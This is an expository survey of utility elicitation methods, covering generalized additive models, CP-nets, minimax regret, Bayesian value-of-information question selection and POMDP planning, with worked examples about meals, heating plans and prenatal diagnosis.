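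The first function can assign any value to each pair of starter and main course, and the second can do the same for each pair of main course and wine. With ten options for each course and for the wine, this form needs 188 numbers, compared with 998 for an unrestricted function and 26 for an additive one. Gonzales and Perny add dessert as a separate term, since it may not interact with anything else.

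The formula depends on a condition that resembles additive independence but compares the probabilities of groups of attributes. The diner must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever they give the same chance of every starter–main pair and every main–wine pair. We can check this with a version of the earlier test that holds the main course fixed. If the main is fish, an even chance of salad with white wine or soup with red must be as good as an even chance of salad with red or soup with white. Bacchus and Grove call this *conditional additive independence* because starter and wine are additively independent once the main course is fixed.

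Bacchus and Grove represent such conditions by a graph with a line between attributes that interact. For the meal, lines run from starter to main course and from main course to wine. Removing the main course disconnects the starter from the wine, which shows that they are conditionally additively independent given the main course. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph that captures all its conditional additive independencies exactly. The graph also makes expected utility easier to compute, because a system needs probabilities only for starter–main and main–wine pairs, not for every complete meal.

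GAI can also represent some structure that such a graph can't. If every pair among three attributes interacts but the three have no further joint effect, the utility function is a sum of three two-attribute terms. But the graph joins every attribute to every other, as it would for a function with no structure.

Because the terms overlap, the system can add any amount to u₁ for a given main course and subtract it from u₂ without changing the utility of any meal. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* gives an example in which one pair scores 10 and another 5. Shifting 5 units each way reverses those scores without changing the overall utility function. The diner therefore can't give a definite answer to "How good is salad and fish?" until the system defines what each term means.

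### Networks of rankings

A system can also avoid numbers by storing preferences as conditional rankings. In a *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, each attribute has a ranking of its levels that may depend on other attributes. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of preferring red wine with meat and white wine with fish, all else being equal. "All else being equal" means the ranking must hold for every fixed combination of the remaining attributes. This requirement is a conditional form of preferential independence.

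The best outcome is easy to find if the dependencies contain no cycles. The system picks the best main course, then the best wine for that main course, and so on. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that this takes time proportional to the size of the network. Deciding whether one given outcome is better than another can be far harder. It is NP-hard even without cycles, so no known method is fast in every case. The system may need to find a long chain of intermediate outcomes, each improving on the previous one in a single attribute.

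There may be no such chain. If a diner prefers meat to fish and cake to fruit, and neither preference depends on the other, the network doesn't rank meat with fruit against fish with cake. The diner may still clearly prefer one of those meals, but the network can't represent that preference, so the missing ranking isn't evidence that the diner's preferences are incomplete.

*CP-nets* (2011) uses weaker assumptions for good reason, since it describes additive independence as a very strong property and conditional additive independence as more promising in practice. But a CP-net stores only rankings, which were not enough to choose between economy and steady heating. A CP-net is more useful when the system can choose every attribute itself and the result is certain, as when someone configures a product.

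### Questions about a few attributes at a time

Gonzales and Perny elicit a GAI utility function by starting from a reference meal and changing a few parts of it. Because the function's terms overlap, they can set some values to zero, and they find the rest by asking lottery questions in a fixed order. Every question describes complete meals, although most of their parts stay the same. Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier object that complete outcomes are too hard for people to compare when there are more than a few attributes. Their paper *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* instead uses questions that omit most attributes.

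In the meal example, suppose dessert is a separate term. When the system asks about starter and main course, it fixes the wine at its reference level, say red, because wine shares a group with the main course. It doesn't mention dessert, because dessert contributes the same amount to both sides of any comparison. The *local value* of soup and fish is its probability equivalent in a lottery between the diner's favourite and least favourite starter–main pairs. With four attributes, the question omits very little, but in a large problem it omits most of the description.

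Local values for different groups are on different scales. For each group, the system therefore needs the utilities of two complete outcomes: one with the group at its best and one with it at its worst, with everything else at the reference level. The difference between them is the group's weight, λ. The system then corrects for the overlap. For starter, main course and wine,

u = λ₁ · v₁(starter, main) + λ₂ · [v₂(main, wine) − v₂(main, red)],

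apart from a constant that doesn't affect decisions. The subtraction keeps the main course from counting twice. With m groups, the procedure needs at most 2m utilities of complete outcomes, and only m if the reference outcome is also the worst one. An additive model with m attributes needs the same number.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses yes-or-no questions because exact indifference points are hard to give. Users say whether they prefer one partial outcome to another, or to a lottery with a stated chance. They answer the same kinds of questions about the complete outcomes that set the weights. The paper tests the method on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion configurations. A generalized additive independence (GAI) model with 13 groups, none larger than five attributes, reduces the problem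 to 378 parameters.

The system looked for the car with the smallest worst-case loss, given the answers so far. In most versions of the test, that loss fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even when the system asked only about partial outcomes. Limiting the system to comparisons between two partial outcomes worked less well, although it was effective for about the first ten questions. The loss reached zero only when the system could also ask about complete outcomes, because questions about partial outcomes leave the weights uncertain.

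A second test used a database of 186 apartments described by eight attributes. The GAI model had 156 parameters, while scoring each apartment separately would take 184 numbers once the scores of the best and worst were fixed. The saving is small because the list of apartments is short, but the model still lets the system ask about fewer attributes at a time and evaluate apartments added later.

Simulated users answered all the questions in these tests, and their utility functions had the structure that the system assumed, so the results show how quickly the method works when the groups are right. Braziunas and Boutilier leave finding the groups and experimenting with people to future work. Many of their questions also involve comparing a guaranteed result with a gamble, so the format effects that Hershey and Schoemaker found could distort the local values.

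### What a wrong assumption costs

Kárný claims, without giving figures, that preferences over attributes depend on each other in most applications and that imposing independence makes elicitation results significantly worse. Gonzales and Perny also consider additive and multilinear functions inadequate in many practical situations, and support this with invented examples about meals. Additive models are nonetheless by far the most common in practice, according to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*. They may be popular because they are easy to elicit, and their popularity is weak evidence of their accuracy.

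The two parts of Kárný's claim need separate evidence, because dependence between attributes could be nearly universal and still rarely change a decision. If an additive function is within ε of the true utility for every result, its expected value is within ε of the true expected utility for every decision, so the decision it favours can fall short of the best one by at most 2ε. For the householder's shower, the closest additive function gives 0.9 to having both, 0.4 to either one and −0.1 to neither. It is off by 0.1 everywhere, so the loss can't exceed 0.2. The loss approaches that limit when heating both together succeeds on just under half of mornings. These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement of people's preferences.

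A study of how much independence assumptions worsen decisions would have to compare the decisions that different models recommend to the same people, since a model can fit their preferences badly and still recommend good decisions. It would also have to count the errors people make when they are asked more questions. At the rates used above, the 368 numbers for a chain of pairs would take four and a half hours to elicit, compared with half an hour for the additive form. A householder who loses concentration after the first hour could make enough errors that the chain of pairs describes their preferences worse than the additive form, even though it can represent preferences more accurately.

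Sometimes a better choice of attributes removes the problem. The system could replace bathroom temperature and hot water with a single four-level attribute for the state of the shower, and add its utility to that of the energy bill. This handles the interaction exactly, provided the householder's feelings about the shower don't depend on the bill. The system can check this with the fifty-fifty test before it asks anything else.

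Kárný sees a deeper fault in standard Bayesian decision making, which is that it has no unambiguous rule for combining preferences about single attributes into preferences about all of them together. The results of Fishburn and of Keeney and Raiffa, however, provide a definite rule for each independence condition. It is difficult to establish which condition a participant meets, and a builder who can't do so still has to choose a rule. Kárný's own method for constructing an ideal distribution includes an additive rule.

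## How can a system decide while preferences are only partly known?

An additive utility function for five attributes takes 44 numbers, but a householder may give up after supplying six. The controller still has to choose a setting that evening, and it can often choose well because many of the missing numbers wouldn't change the choice.

Suppose the controller has three heating plans, and the householder judges them by comfort and savings, each scored from 0 to 1. Plan A scores 0.9 for comfort and 0.2 for savings, plan B scores 0.5 and 0.7, and plan C scores 0.2 and 0.9. These scores are already averages over the environment model, which is all that an additive utility function needs. If comfort has weight w and savings has weight 1 − w, the expected utilities are

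EU(A) = 0.2 + 0.7w

EU(B) = 0.7 − 0.2w

EU(C) = 0.9 − 0.7w.

From earlier answers, the system knows only that w lies between 0.4 and 0.7. (This example and its variations below are invented illustrations.)

### Sets of utility functions

Each weight in the range gives a different utility function, so the system has a set U of utility functions. Under Aumann's rule, the system ranks two plans only if no two functions in U put them in opposite orders. B and C tie at w = 0.4 and B is better at every higher weight, so B ranks above C. The order of A and B reverses at w = 5/9 (about 0.56), so neither ranks above the other.

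*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) gave this approach a precise foundation. If a participant's preferences over lotteries meet the standard conditions except completeness, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, some set of utility functions represents them exactly. The theorem covers any finite list of results and many infinite ones.

Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For example, the function with w = 0.5 is a weighted average of the functions with w = 0.4 and w = 0.7. If those two both rank B above C, so does every weighted average of them. These two functions therefore represent the same preferences as the whole range from 0.4 to 0.7. The preferences give no reason to consider a weight of 0.5 more plausible than 0.6.

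With a set like this, the householder may have a precise weight that the system hasn't discovered yet, in which case another question helps. But they may also have no settled view on A and B, as was true of many subjects in the experiments on incomplete preferences. The set may then already be a full description of what the householder wants.

### Four rules for choosing

The table lists what the system can calculate for each plan. Expected utility is linear in w, so the lowest utility and the largest loss each occur at an end of the range.

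| Plan | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.7 | Lowest utility | Maximum regret | Average over a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.585 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.590 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.515 |

The most cautious approach is to discard only *dominated* options, those that rank below some other option under Aumann's rule. Here, that removes C and keeps A and B. This approach assumes nothing beyond what the householder has said, and it works well if a person will pick from the shortlist. A controller that has to act on its own needs another rule to choose among the remaining options.

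It could maximise the worst case by choosing the plan with the highest minimum utility. That is B, at 0.56.

Minimax regret looks at losses instead of levels. The regret of a decision d under a utility function u is what the participant loses by getting d instead of the best decision for u:

R(d, u) = max over d′ of EU(d′) − EU(d), with both expected utilities calculated from u.

The system finds the largest regret of each decision over all functions in U and picks the decision whose largest regret is smallest. If w is 0.4, choosing A loses 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14. If w is 0.7, choosing B loses 0.13 and choosing C loses 0.28. The system therefore picks B again, narrowly over A.

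The fourth rule puts a prior distribution on w and maximises expected utility, averaging over the weights as well as the results. If every weight in the range is equally likely, the expected utility is 0.590 for B and 0.585 for A, so the rule chooses B. The utilities are linear in w, so only the mean of the prior matters. The mean here is 0.55, and the rule would favour A if it were above 5/9.

The three rules that pick a single plan all pick B, but this result depends on the scale and origin the builder chooses for each utility function. So far, every function has assigned 0 to the worst scores on both attributes and 1 to the best. Suppose the builder subtracts w from each function, so that a plan with full comfort and no savings always has utility 0. The lowest utility becomes −0.01 for A and −0.14 for B, so the worst-case rule picks A. This shift doesn't affect regret, which is a difference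 between two utilities, but changing the scale does. If the builder divides each function by 1 − w, so that the full range of savings is always worth one unit, the maximum regret is 0.23 for A and 0.43 for B. Minimax regret then picks A, and so does the uniform prior. Only the test for dominated options gives the same result on every scale. If the savings score is proportional to euros saved, dividing by 1 − w measures regret in money, which is a good reason to use that scale. The rest of the example keeps the original scale for simplicity.

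Adding an option can also change which plan minimax regret selects, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the system adds plan D, which scores 1 for comfort and 0.05 for savings. At w = 0.7, D's utility is 0.715, which raises B's maximum regret to 0.155. A's maximum regret stays at 0.14 and D's is 0.19, so the system switches from B to A. This can't happen with the worst-case rule or a prior. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, acknowledge the problem and add that Savage, who introduced the criterion, had no categorical defence of it. They still recommend it, mainly because it works well for choosing which questions to ask.

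### Asking until the regret is small

Boutilier and colleagues assume that the user has a true utility function and that U contains every utility function consistent with the user's answers so far. Regret measures how much utility the user could lose because the system doesn't know which function in U is the true one. The system computes the minimax regret and, if it is above a chosen limit, asks the user a question. It then removes from U the functions that the answer rules out and computes the minimax regret again.

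Their most successful way of picking questions compares the current recommendation with the alternative that would cause it the most regret. In the heating example these are B and A, so the system asks "A or B?" If the householder says A, w is above 5/9. Whichever plan they choose is the best at every remaining weight, so one answer removes all the regret, although w could still be anywhere in a range about 0.15 wide. Asking "A or C?" could leave a regret of 0.05, and asking "B or C?" would add nothing because B is already at least as good as C at every possible weight.

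Boutilier and colleagues expected comparisons of this kind to work well but did not test them. Their experiments instead used questions about single parameters of a generalised additive (GAI) utility function. The system picks the parameter with the widest remaining range among those that make up the recommendation and its rival, and asks whether its value is above the midpoint of that range. It can pose this as a choice between a sure result and a lottery.

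A simpler method uses each question to halve the widest range anywhere in the model, whether or not that range affects the current decision. With n parameters, it is guaranteed to bring the regret below ε after at most n · log₂(m/ε) questions, where m is the sum of the widest range in each group of attributes.

The calculation has to be fast enough for a conversation, and with billions of options the system can't compare every pair. It first finds the option that does best against a short list of rivals. Then it searches all feasible options for the rival that would cause the most regret about this choice, adds it to the list, and repeats until no rival would cause more regret than those already listed. With starting bounds that Boutilier and colleagues chose by hand, the car-rental problem described earlier required adding 63 rivals. A house-buying problem with 20 attributes and about 48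 million configurations required seven.

The tests on both problems used 45 simulated users. For the cars, minimax regret started at about 18% of the utility of the best option, fell below 2% after 80 questions and was almost zero by 160. For the houses, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Computing each question exactly took 83 seconds on average for the cars, but a limit of five seconds per question made almost no difference to the results. A shortcut that skips the regret calculation and asks about the options with the highest possible and highest guaranteed utility took only a tenth of a second and did almost as well. The method with the guarantee did much worse on the cars because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had.

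A hundred questions is a lot for someone renting a car, though Boutilier and colleagues consider 160 reasonable when the stakes are high. Their simulated users also answered every question correctly. None of the methods asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one, so U never becomes empty, but the system also can't detect a mistake. If a householder with w = 0.7 answers B by accident, the system reports zero regret while the householder loses 0.13.

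When a user answers "I don't know", Boutilier and colleagues suggest a constraint that requires the two options to have similar utilities. This is right for someone who is nearly indifferent. But Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects tended to give this answer when payoffs were far apart, and for them the constraint would rule out utility functions that the system should keep.

### Comparing the strength of preferences

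The weight w kept the example small by assuming an additive utility function. Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, make no assumption about how attributes combine. They describe the participant by a *preference system*, which consists of two relations that may both have gaps. The ordinal relation contains comparisons between results, such as "a is at least as good as a′". The cardinal relation compares exchanges, such as "getting a instead of a′ is worth at least as much as getting b instead of b′". A utility function fits the system if u(a) ≥ u(a′) for every comparison of results and

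u(a) − u(a′) ≥ u(b) − u(b′)

for every comparison of exchanges, with equality exactly where the participant is indifferent. All the functions that fit make up the set U.

Asking people for the cardinal relation directly takes too many questions. With ten results, the ordinal relation needs 45 questions and the cardinal one up to 4,950, and the total grows with the fourth power of the number of results. Jansen and colleagues therefore ask only the ranking questions and infer the strength of preferences from how people answer them.

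One procedure measures how long the participant takes to answer each question. It assumes that a faster answer means a stronger preference and that indifference takes longest. If this holds for every pair, the times give the whole cardinal relation without further questions. A shorter version skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones by transitivity, and calculates the missing time by assuming that the reciprocals of the times add up. If a participant takes two seconds to choose a over b and three to choose b over c, the procedure assigns 1.2 seconds to the choice of a over c, since 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/1.2.

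Jansen and colleagues call the assumption about reciprocals rather strong. The link between response speed and preference strength is also doubtful. Halevy and colleagues' subjects took longer over rectangles than over squares, apparently because rectangles gave them two dimensions to weigh. A system that used response times would record this delay as a weak preference.

For participants who don't fit the assumptions about time, the second procedure asks for a label with each ranking. The participant can mark a pair as incomparable, equal, ranked with no view on the strength, or ranked with a strength from 1 to some maximum. Pairs with higher numbers go above pairs with lower ones in the cardinal relation. Pairs with the same number stay unranked relative to each other unless the system asks about them again in a later round. Given enough rounds, any scale with at least two strengths recovers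 the full preference system if the participant uses the labels consistently and makes full use of them in each round.

The largest saving comes from stopping early. Each truthful answer can only remove functions from U, so an option that is best under all the functions in U will remain best whatever the participant says next. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with two options whose results depend on which of four equally likely states occurs. They ask the participant one question per state:

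| State | Option with the better result | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 2 |
| 2 | Second | 1 |
| 3 | Second | 2 |
| 4 | First | 3 |

The first option's advantage in state 1 outweighs its disadvantage in state 2, and its advantage in state 4 outweighs its disadvantage in state 3. It therefore has the higher expected utility under every utility function that fits the answers. This takes four questions, whereas comparing every pair of the eight results would take 28, and nobody has to put a number on any utility. The argument also works without exact probabilities, as long as the system knows that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2 and state 4 at least as likely as state 3.

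With three options the savings were smaller. In 100 simulated interviews, asking in random order took a median of 14 questions. Asking first about the pairs that most previous users had ranked the same way reduced this to 12. Jansen and colleagues also simulated a population in which half the users had roughly the reverse preferences of the other half. Simple frequencies did not help with this population, but a method that compared the current user's answers with those of earlier users needed 11 questions instead of 15. Real data would probably help less, because the earlier users were also simulated, with preferences scattered around either the current user's preferences or their exact reverse.

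Early stopping needs one option that is at least as good as all the others under every function in U. If the householder's preferences really cover the whole range from 0.4 to 0.7, no plan meets this condition, and the system will finish its questions without a recommendation. Jansen and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which ranks one option above another only if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the other's highest. B's expected utility can be as low as 0.56 and C's as high as 0.62, so this rule can't rank B above C, even though B is never worse than C at the same weight.

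### Treating preferences as random

A system can always reach a decision by putting a probability distribution on the preference weights. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one to estimate how much the best decision would vary. Liu and colleagues study the design of a ground vehicle with four objectives: a short rear overhang, a short body, a large area of track on the ground and a small turning diameter. Longer tracks spread the load better but make the vehicle harder to turn, so the best design depends on the weights. They draw 1,000 sets of positive weights from a truncated normal distribution and compute the best design for each.

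For car-like steering, the turning diameter is assumed to be a linear function of the dimensions, so the best design is always at a corner of the feasible region. Only five designs came up, and one accounted for 50.5% of the draws. For vehicles that steer like a tank, the turning diameter is quadratic, and the best design varied continuously with the weights.

With a uniform prior, the same calculation for the heating plans makes B the best plan 52% of the time and A 48% of the time. The choice shouldn't be based on these frequencies, because they don't measure how much better one plan is than the other. Suppose w is 0.54 with probability 0.6 and 0.7 with probability 0.4. B is best more often, but its utility is only 0.014 higher than A's when w is 0.54 and 0.13 lower when w is 0.7, so A has the higher expected utility.

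Liu and colleagues summarise the spread of the best designs by their *Fréchet variance*, here the average squared distance from the mean design. They suggest that a large value means the system may need more information about preferences. This can mislead in the same way, because two vehicles with very different dimensions might be almost equally good for the buyer, and more questions would then bring little benefit. Maximum regret and expected loss measure that benefit more directly.

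The variance also depends heavily on the distribution of the weights. Liu and colleagues chose this distribution themselves because they treat elicitation as outside their scope. With car-like steering, the variance was 0.27. It fell to 0.13 when they reduced the variance of each weight from 0.5 to 0.1, and to 0.009 when they tripled the mean weight on turning diameter. An engineer who assumes a distribution without asking the buyer about their preferences could therefore find the recommendation either stable or unstable, depending on the distribution chosen.

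### The dispute between sets and priors

The strongest reason to avoid a prior is that it adds information the participant never gave. The householder's answers only place w between 0.4 and 0.7. The system would choose B under a prior with a mean of 0.55 and A under one with a mean of 0.56, yet nothing the householder has said favours either prior. Boutilier and colleagues add that a sensible prior for a wide range of users is hard to construct, and that computing with distributions over utility functions requires approximations. Bounds are usually easier to obtain and update.

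They also argue that a good average does little for a user whose own result is poor. Companies that used automated elicitation in procurement complained about this and wanted a guarantee that they were not missing large savings, even if that was unlikely. Minimax regret gives a guarantee that holds for any prior on the set. The householder's loss from choosing B is at most 0.13 whatever w is, so the expected loss can't exceed 0.13. Under the uniform prior it is about 0.03.

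But the limits of a set can be as arbitrary as the mean of a prior. If the range for w went up to 0.72 instead of 0.7, the maximum regret of B would be 0.148, and the minimax-regret choice would be A. A limit from the householder's own answer is hard to object to, but the system's builder usually sets the first limits, as in Boutilier and colleagues' experiments.

A set also leaves out evidence that the system may have about which weights are likely. If nearly all previous householders had weights close to 0.65, a reasonable prior would favour A, which is better than B by 0.085 at that weight. Minimax regret does not use their data and still selects B, to protect against a weight near 0.4 that hardly anyone has. Boutilier and colleagues reply that such caution matters little when a few questions can bring the regret close to zero. This is convincing if the user is patient, but much less so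 if the user stops after three questions. *UCP-Networks* (2013; first presented in 2001), an earlier paper on the same approach, recommends minimax regret only when the system has no information about how likely each utility function is.

The meaning of a probability for w depends on which of the two situations the set describes. If the householder has a precise weight, the probability is a guess about a fact, and the system can improve it by learning from other people. If they have no settled trade-off between comfort and savings, there is no such fact, and a system that uses a prior or minimax regret settles a question the householder has left open. Keeping every undominated plan avoids this, but someone else then has to choose among the plans.

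A system can also use a prior to choose its questions and a set of possible utility functions to make the final decision. Boutilier and colleagues suggest choosing questions by their probable value and making the final decision by regret. Similarly, in Jansen and colleagues' simulations, data on earlier users affect only the order of the questions, and the system recommends an option only if it is best under every remaining utility function. If the prior is wrong, the system asks some unnecessary questions, but its guarantee on the final decision still holds as long as the answers are correct.

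## How does a system choose which question to ask next?

With a prior over utility functions, a system can estimate how much an answer would improve its decision before it asks the question. In the heating example, earlier answers put w, the weight on comfort, between 0.4 and 0.7. If every weight in that range is equally likely, plan B is ahead of plan A by only 0.590 to 0.585. The system could ask "A or B?", ask about something else, or leave the householder alone and choose B. The best course depends on how much the likely answers would improve the choice and on how much the householder dislikes being asked. (The calculations for the heating plans are again illustrations.)

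### The Bayesian loop

The system begins with a prior distribution P(u) over the participant's possible utility functions. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the decision with the highest expected utility, averaging over the possible utility functions as well as the possible results.
2. If further questions promise too little benefit, recommend that decision and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask a question q and record the answer r.
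4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule and go back to step 1.

For a finite list of utility functions, the update is

P(u | r) = Pr(r | q, u) · P(u) / Σ Pr(r | q, u′) · P(u′), where the sum is over every function u′ on the list.

The factor Pr(r | q, u) is the response model. If the system assumes that the participant never makes a mistake, each answer rules out the utility functions that contradict it. A model that allows for mistakes can give every question the same chance of a wrong answer, say 20%.

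The *logit* model makes mistakes more likely when the options are close. For the question "A or B?" it is

Pr(A | u) = exp(β · EU(A)) / [exp(β · EU(A)) + exp(β · EU(B))],

with both expected utilities calculated from u. The number β describes how reliable the participant is. At β = 0 the answer is a coin toss, and mistakes disappear as β grows. With β = 20, a householder whose weight is 0.7 says "A" 93% of the time, because A is better for them by 0.13. A householder whose weight is 0.54 is slightly better off with B, but still says "A" 43% of the time.

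### What an answer is worth

The *expected value of information* of a question is the average expected utility of the best decision after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best decision now:

A system can choose the question q with the highest expected value of information, EVOI(q) = [Σ_r Pr(r | q) · max_d EU(d | r)] − max_d EU(d). The first term is the expected utility of the best decision d after each possible answer r, weighted by the probability of that answer. The second term is the expected utility of the best decision without asking the question.

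Here EU(d | r) is the expected utility of d under the updated distribution. A and B tie at w = 5/9, so an error-free answer to "A or B?" places w on one side of that point.

| Answer | Probability | Average w afterwards | Best plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.481 | 0.628 | A | 0.639 |
| B | 0.519 | 0.478 | B | 0.604 |

The probability-weighted average of the two expected utilities is 0.621. Without the question, the system would choose B, with an expected utility of 0.590, so the question is worth 0.031. "A or C?" is worth 0.027, because those plans tie at w = 0.5, which divides the range in a less useful place. "B or C?" is worth nothing, because its answer is already certain.

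Mistakes lower these values by an amount that depends on which mistakes the householder makes as well as how many. If 20% of answers are wrong regardless of the householder's weight, "A or B?" is worth 0.018. Under the logit model with β = 20, about 23% of answers are wrong, but the question is worth 0.021. This is because most of the logit mistakes come from householders who value the two plans almost equally, so they lose little by getting the wrong one.

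The system should ask a question if its value exceeds the burden of answering it, measured on the same scale. The *expected loss* of stopping now is the average regret of the recommended decision, which for plan B is also 0.031. No series of questions can gain more than this, so the system can safely stop if answering a single question would burden the householder by more than 0.031.

### A test on prenatal diagnosis

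*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the loop to a medical decision. Two tests, amniocentesis and chorionic villus sampling, can detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is riskier but more accurate, and doctors can do it sooner. A woman has to decide whether to have a test and, after the result, whether to continue the pregnancy.

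Clinicians had often used one utility function for everybody, which led to a recommendation that all women over 35 be tested. In Chajewska and colleagues' model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and having a child with Down's syndrome, so a uniform recommendation would suit few groups of women. But the model had 108 outcomes, far too many for a full interview.

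Chajewska and colleagues used 51 utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. They estimated the prior from four fifths of these functions, tested the system on the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups. Each question compared a guaranteed outcome with a lottery that gave the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. The system could move to a different outcome after every answer, rather than adjusting p until the woman was indifferent, because it needed only enough information to choose a course of action.

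The system doesn't have to try every chance p between 0 and 1. With the other utilities held at their averages, the expected utility of each course of action is a straight line when plotted against the utility of one outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable p lies where two of these lines cross. In the heating example, the best threshold t for the question "is w above t?" is likewise 5/9, where A and B tie. The proof assumes that the unknown utilities are independent in the prior, though the method can be extended to some priors in which they are correlated.

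The system stopped when the expected loss fell below a set limit. With the looser of two limits, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter limit, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015 on average. *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) described an earlier method, based on classification techniques, that needed many more questions in the same domain and gave no guarantee about the loss.

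The chosen values of p were also fairly easy to judge. Over 20 questions, they were on average 0.21 away from the value at which the woman would have been indifferent. People answer most reliably when p is far from that value, so a system that avoids it should receive fewer wrong answers.

The system usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than too few. But the women in the test came from the same study as the women whose data formed the prior, so the result doesn't show how the system would perform at a clinic with different patients. Because they had only 51 utility functions, Chajewska and colleagues had to treat the utilities of different outcomes as unrelated and assume that they didn't change with age. The answers in the test came from stored utility functions instead of live patients, and the system treated every answer as correct.

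### Planning several questions ahead

Suppose the householder answers almost at random, with β = 1. An answer of "A" raises the average of w from 0.550 to 0.553, but plan A becomes the better choice only above 0.556. The system will choose B whatever the answer, so the question has an expected value of zero. Two independent answers of "A" would raise the average to 0.557 and change the choice, but a system that considers only one question at a time has no reason to ask the first.

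*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with much more at stake. Six outcomes are arranged in a circle. The participant gets a utility between 0.9 and 1 from two neighbouring outcomes and almost none from the other four, but the system doesn't know which pair the participant prefers. Six of the system's decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. A seventh guarantees a safe outcome with an average utility of 0.75.

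Before any questions, each risky decision has an expected utility of 0.35. If the participant confirms that they love outcome 6, the best risky decision rises to 0.725, which is still below 0.75. A "no" leaves the risky decisions even further below that. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has an expected value of zero. But two or three correct answers identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, a gain of 0.20. Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question reduces that gain by at most 0.06.

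According to Boutilier, a one-step system, which asks a question only when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, asks nothing here and recommends the safe decision. Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule would continue the interview because the expected loss is 0.20, but the system would have no basis for choosing between questions.

Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a model of a series of decisions in which the true state is hidden and each observation gives some information about it. The hidden state is the participant's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The system can either ask a question or make a final decision. The value of being in a position where its current distribution is P is

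V(P) = the larger of max over d of EU(d) and max over q of [−c(q) + γ · Σ Pr(r | q) · V(Pᵣ)],

where c(q) is the cost of the question, Pᵣ is the distribution after answer r, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards. The value of a question now includes the value of every question that might follow it. The formula also provides the stopping rule, because the system makes its final decision as soon as doing so is worth at least as much as any question.

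Solving this equation exactly is impractical. The system needs a value for every possible distribution over utility functions, and each question about a lottery can use any probability between 0 and 1. If answers may be wrong, each one also splits every part of the distribution in two, so ten questions can turn one simple distribution into 1,024 pieces. Boutilier therefore approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function, fitted before the interview.

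On a personal computer of the time, this preparation took about 3.3 hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. At the speed he reports, a problem with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions would have taken about 38 hours. After this preparation, the system could pick each question in a few hundredths of a second. It generally asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones because the approximation was too crude. The example shows that planning ahead can matter a lot, but the experiments don't establish that this approximation produces good plans.

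### Sampling possible interviews

A system can also plan during the interview and consider only what might follow from the answers it already has, but there are still far too many possibilities to check. Eight options give 28 pairs to compare, and there are about 125 billion possible sequences of eight different comparisons, even before counting the possible answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, sample these interviews with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a technique that helped the Go program AlphaGo succeed. The method builds a tree in which each branch is a possible next question. It follows a branch, completes the interview with random questions, and predicts the answers from the current posterior. It then scores the simulated interview by how much the answers reduced the variance of the utility function's parameters. It runs more simulations on branches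 with high average scores, but reserves some for branches it has rarely tried. After a set number of simulations, it asks the question with the highest average score, then starts the search again once the participant replies.

Every simulated interview requires new posteriors, so they have to be quick to compute. Wang and colleagues use an additive utility function made of straight segments, a uniform prior over its parameters, and the logit response model. The resulting posterior has no exact formula, so they approximate it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, which takes less than a second.

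In tests on simulated participants, with six to ten options, two to five attributes and up to eight questions, the search left less uncertainty than six other ways of choosing questions, including some that also look ahead. Its advantage usually grew as the interview went on.

A question can reduce the variance without improving the decision, since some parts of the utility function don't affect the choice. Wang and colleagues want to learn the participant's preferences over all the options, so variance is a reasonable target. A controller that only has to choose tonight's heating plan would do better to score simulated interviews by expected utility.

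### When the assumptions are wrong

A misleading prior can prevent the system from asking the question that would expose the problem. Suppose the builder concludes from data on previous householders that w must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, but a new householder has a weight of 0.45. Plan A is best at every weight in that range, so the system calculates an expected loss of zero, asks nothing and picks A. The householder loses 0.095 compared with plan B. Even if the system asked questions, no answer could give a positive probability to a weight that the prior had excluded.

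A wider prior protects against this but requires more questions. Chajewska and colleagues also suggest mixing several bell-shaped distributions when a population contains groups with very different preferences. But data on other people can't show how to compare one person's utility scale with another's. Boutilier acknowledges that averaging over utility functions requires an assumption about how the scales compare, and suggests that readers uneasy with this think of utility as an amount of money.

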